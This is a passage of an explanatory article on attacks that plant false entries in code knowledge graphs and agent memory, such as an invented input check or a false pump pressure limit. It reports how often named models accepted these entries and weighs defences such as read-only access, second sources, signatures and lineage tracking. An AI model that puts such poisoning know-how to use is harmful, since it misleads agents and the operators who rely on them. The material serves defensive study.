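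Acceptance also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked for an analysis of the function's security instead of a yes or no, acceptance fell to 3.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9 percent for GPT-5-mini and 55.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tended to hedge, which is not the same as detecting the false entry. An operator who asks whether P7 may run at 8 bar also needs a yes or no.

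### Tool results, plain text and the test prefix

GPT-5.1 accepted the false claim in all 30 trials when it received the graph's records through a tool, but in none of 30 when the researchers described the records in the prompt. The researchers attribute this difference solely to how the records were delivered. They say models treat a tool result as an observation and don't verify it as they might verify a claim.

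Their other results make this less certain. In some tests, they added the prefix "SecurityTest_V2_" to the names of false nodes so that they could find and delete them later. They describe the prefix as a minor cue for scepticism, but in their figures trust is higher with the prefix, or the same:

| Model | Text with prefix | Text without prefix | Tool without prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
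| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changing the names therefore reversed GPT-5.1's result as completely as changing the delivery did. Text results also varied between experiments. With the prefix, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the claim in 8 of 20 trials in one experiment and 1 of 30 in another. The tool returned structured records, while the text version summarised them in a sentence, so the two differed in format as well as channel. It seems that small changes could overturn GPT-5.1's zero, which makes it weak evidence that the model resists false data.

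Delivering a claim through a tool does not always make a model more likely to accept it, either. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim every time it appeared in a user's message. When a tool returned the claim, the model accepted it every time as a structured record, but 40 to 100 percent of the time as plain text, depending on the other settings.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, independently tested the effect of delivery by giving six models the same false content in different ways. The models adopted a false calculation 40.2 percent of the time when it came from a code-running tool, but only 1.8 percent of the time when the user supplied it. They adopted false web search results 75.4 percent of the time when these came from the search tool and 77.4 percent when the user supplied them. A graph lookup is more like a search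 than a calculation, because the model usually can't work out the answer itself. These results give no general rule about delivery, so a developer should test an agent with the tool it will use.

### Which defences worked

In their abstract, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues write that they evaluated five defences, but in their list of contributions and their conclusion they count six. Six is the number for which they report a result:

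| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Give agents read-only access to the database | Removes the direct route |
| Add a second tool that searches the source code | Trust in the false entry fell from 100% to 0–25% |
| Ask whether a particular entry might be fabricated | Models reconsidered in 96.7–100% of trials |
| Ask for a critical review without naming an entry | Models raised doubts about true and false data equally often |
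| Strengthen the system instructions | No measurable effect |
| Show the graph's earlier state | Exposed a new entry but not a changed one |

The paper also discusses audit logs, comparisons of changes across systems, confidence scores, signed provenance, and a design that combines several of these, but it tests none of them.

If an agent has read-only access to the database, nobody can use its connection to insert a false function. This follows from the design, so it needs no experiment with a language model. Neo4j, the database in the study, already supports read-only access, and turning it on may take only one setting. An attacker can still try other routes, such as an administrator's account or the documents and files that the graph takes in automatically.

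The second tool searched the source code and reported that the input check did not exist. Most models then pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation. The test was small, with ten trials for each of three models. The 25 percent comes from two of GPT-5-mini's eight valid trials, so the model's true rate could be from about 3 to 65 percent. The second tool also gave a clear "not found", whereas real evidence is often less definite.

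The choice of second source matters. The agent could explain away the missing task records because programmers often change code without recording a task. A function missing from the code would be harder to explain away, since any function in the graph should exist there. The second source must also be independent of the graph, because a reviewer that reads the same graph will usually repeat the error, as the reviewing agent did in the Graphiti experiment.

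In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) also found that later evidence can correct an agent. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions that required several searches. It scored 44.8 out of 100 with accurate results, 22.3 with no evidence and 4.7 when every search was misleading, so false evidence with nothing to contradict it was worse than none. When accurate results followed an early misleading one, the model scored 39.1.

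Telling a model to be careful is a much weaker defense. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues instructed models to verify all tool responses independently, the models acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning but still accepted the false data. Yang and colleagues told agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, which reduced the adoption of false search results only from 75.4 to 70.0 percent. Their agents could at least search again, but the new results contained the same falsehood.

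Naming the suspicious entry worked well, but it requires someone to suspect that entry already. The researchers report no false alarm rate for this version. They do report one for the general request to be critical, which led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to doubt all the true data as well as all the false data. Naming the entry could therefore have worked partly through suggestion.

Earlier snapshots of the graph don't protect against an attacker who changes an existing record. The researchers showed models a function that had no security review in January and an approved one in March. The models accepted the change in 96.6 to 100 percent of trials, because programmers do fix and review code. A false report that P7 has a new casing exploits the same weakness.

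### How likely is it that an attacker can write?

The attack requires write access, which not every code graph allows. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that use CodeGraph, an index of functions and their connections that never modifies files. An agent that only reads such an index has no reason to change it.

The weakness in the production graph was real and was still there when Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues checked again. Their evidence that such weaknesses are common is weaker. They assessed four other products from public documentation, without attacking them, and judged that only one, Sourcegraph with its assistant Cody, met all five conditions. An attacker would upload a false index to Sourcegraph through the software that builds the code, and limiting agents to read-only access would not prevent this.

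Write access is a much more realistic assumption for a graph that serves as an agent's memory, because the agent has to record what it learns. A factory can't make P7's whole record read-only if the agent must update it. But it could let the agent write observations in one part of the graph and read approved pressure limits from another part that only a separate process can change. The attacker would then have to get that process to approve a false limit, so the protection depends on what evidence the process requires.

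### What a signature proves

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose that each entry should carry a signed link to the event that created or changed it, such as an edit to the source code. To sign an entry, a program computes a short fingerprint of the entry's exact contents and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the manufacturer signs "P7's maximum is 6 bar" and an attacker changes the 6 to a 9, the check fails.

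A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed those exact contents. It does not prove that the signer read the plate correctly, or that nobody stole the key. It also does not show that the entry is current, since the manufacturer's signature on 6 bar remains valid after the fitters install a stronger casing. W3C's standard for signed digital credentials, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), includes the warning that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, write the same point as

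Authenticated(v) ⇏ True(φ(v))

where v is a stored entry and φ(v) is the claim it contains. They add that a claim without sufficient support is not therefore false.

*MutMem* (2026) compares several agent memory systems that use signatures. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested signatures alone in a simulation of three attacks, and they stopped only one. The hardest case is an agent that reads an untrusted page, writes a summary and signs it, because the signature is genuine: the agent did write the summary.

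MemLineage therefore also traces each entry's ancestors and blocks sensitive actions that depend on an untrusted one, much as MAP-Graph does. This stopped all three attacks in the simulation, which used no real language model. The method depends on estimating correctly how much each entry influenced the next. Each link has a weight, and distrust passes along a chain only while the weights stay above a threshold. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30 percent weaker, the weights are

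0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted mark lasts for four steps but not the fifth, so a false claim can lose its warning after repeated summarising. A lower threshold would prevent this but would probably mark more harmless entries as untrusted.

Attackers have already published malicious code with valid signatures. In May 2026, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA (2026), the project behind a standard for signed build records, explains that the malicious packages' build records were accurate and looked the same as those of legitimate packages. The attackers' code was running inside the system that built the packages, so the system correctly recorded that it had built them.

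### Checking the graph against the code

A code graph is easier to check than a graph of most other subjects because an operator can compare it with the code itself. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes an index that a program builds by parsing each source file and collecting its definitions and calls. The operator can build a fresh copy of such a graph from the source files and compare it with the one in use. The invented input check would be missing from the fresh copy.

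Partial updates are less reliable for this purpose. In *Codebase-Memory* (2026), the program rereads a file when its fingerprint changes, which keeps the graph current as programmers edit the code. But if an attacker edits only the graph, the file's fingerprint stays the same, so this kind of update would leave the false entry in place. An occasional full rebuild would remove it.

Even a code graph may contain facts that a parser cannot recover:

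| Statement | What to check it against |
|---|---|
| A function exists | The source code |
| One function can call another | The source code, though some calls depend on what happens when the program runs |
| Security logs go to a particular address | The settings of the running system |
| The security team reviewed a function | The team's own records |
| An input check is adequate | Tests and expert judgement |
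| P7's maximum pressure is 6 bar | The plate on the pump or the manufacturer's records |
| A user prefers short answers | The user |

The first can be checked automatically with almost no effort. In the sixth scenario, the attacker changed a function's record to show that the security team had reviewed the function, and parsing the code again would not reveal whether the review took place.

The authoritative source can also be compromised. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes an attack on 1 June 2026 that began with a Red Hat employee's GitHub account. The attacker used the account to add malicious code without code review, and at least 32 packages were published with valid build records. A graph rebuilt from that code would describe it accurately, including the malicious functions, so an agent would need another reason to distrust the code.
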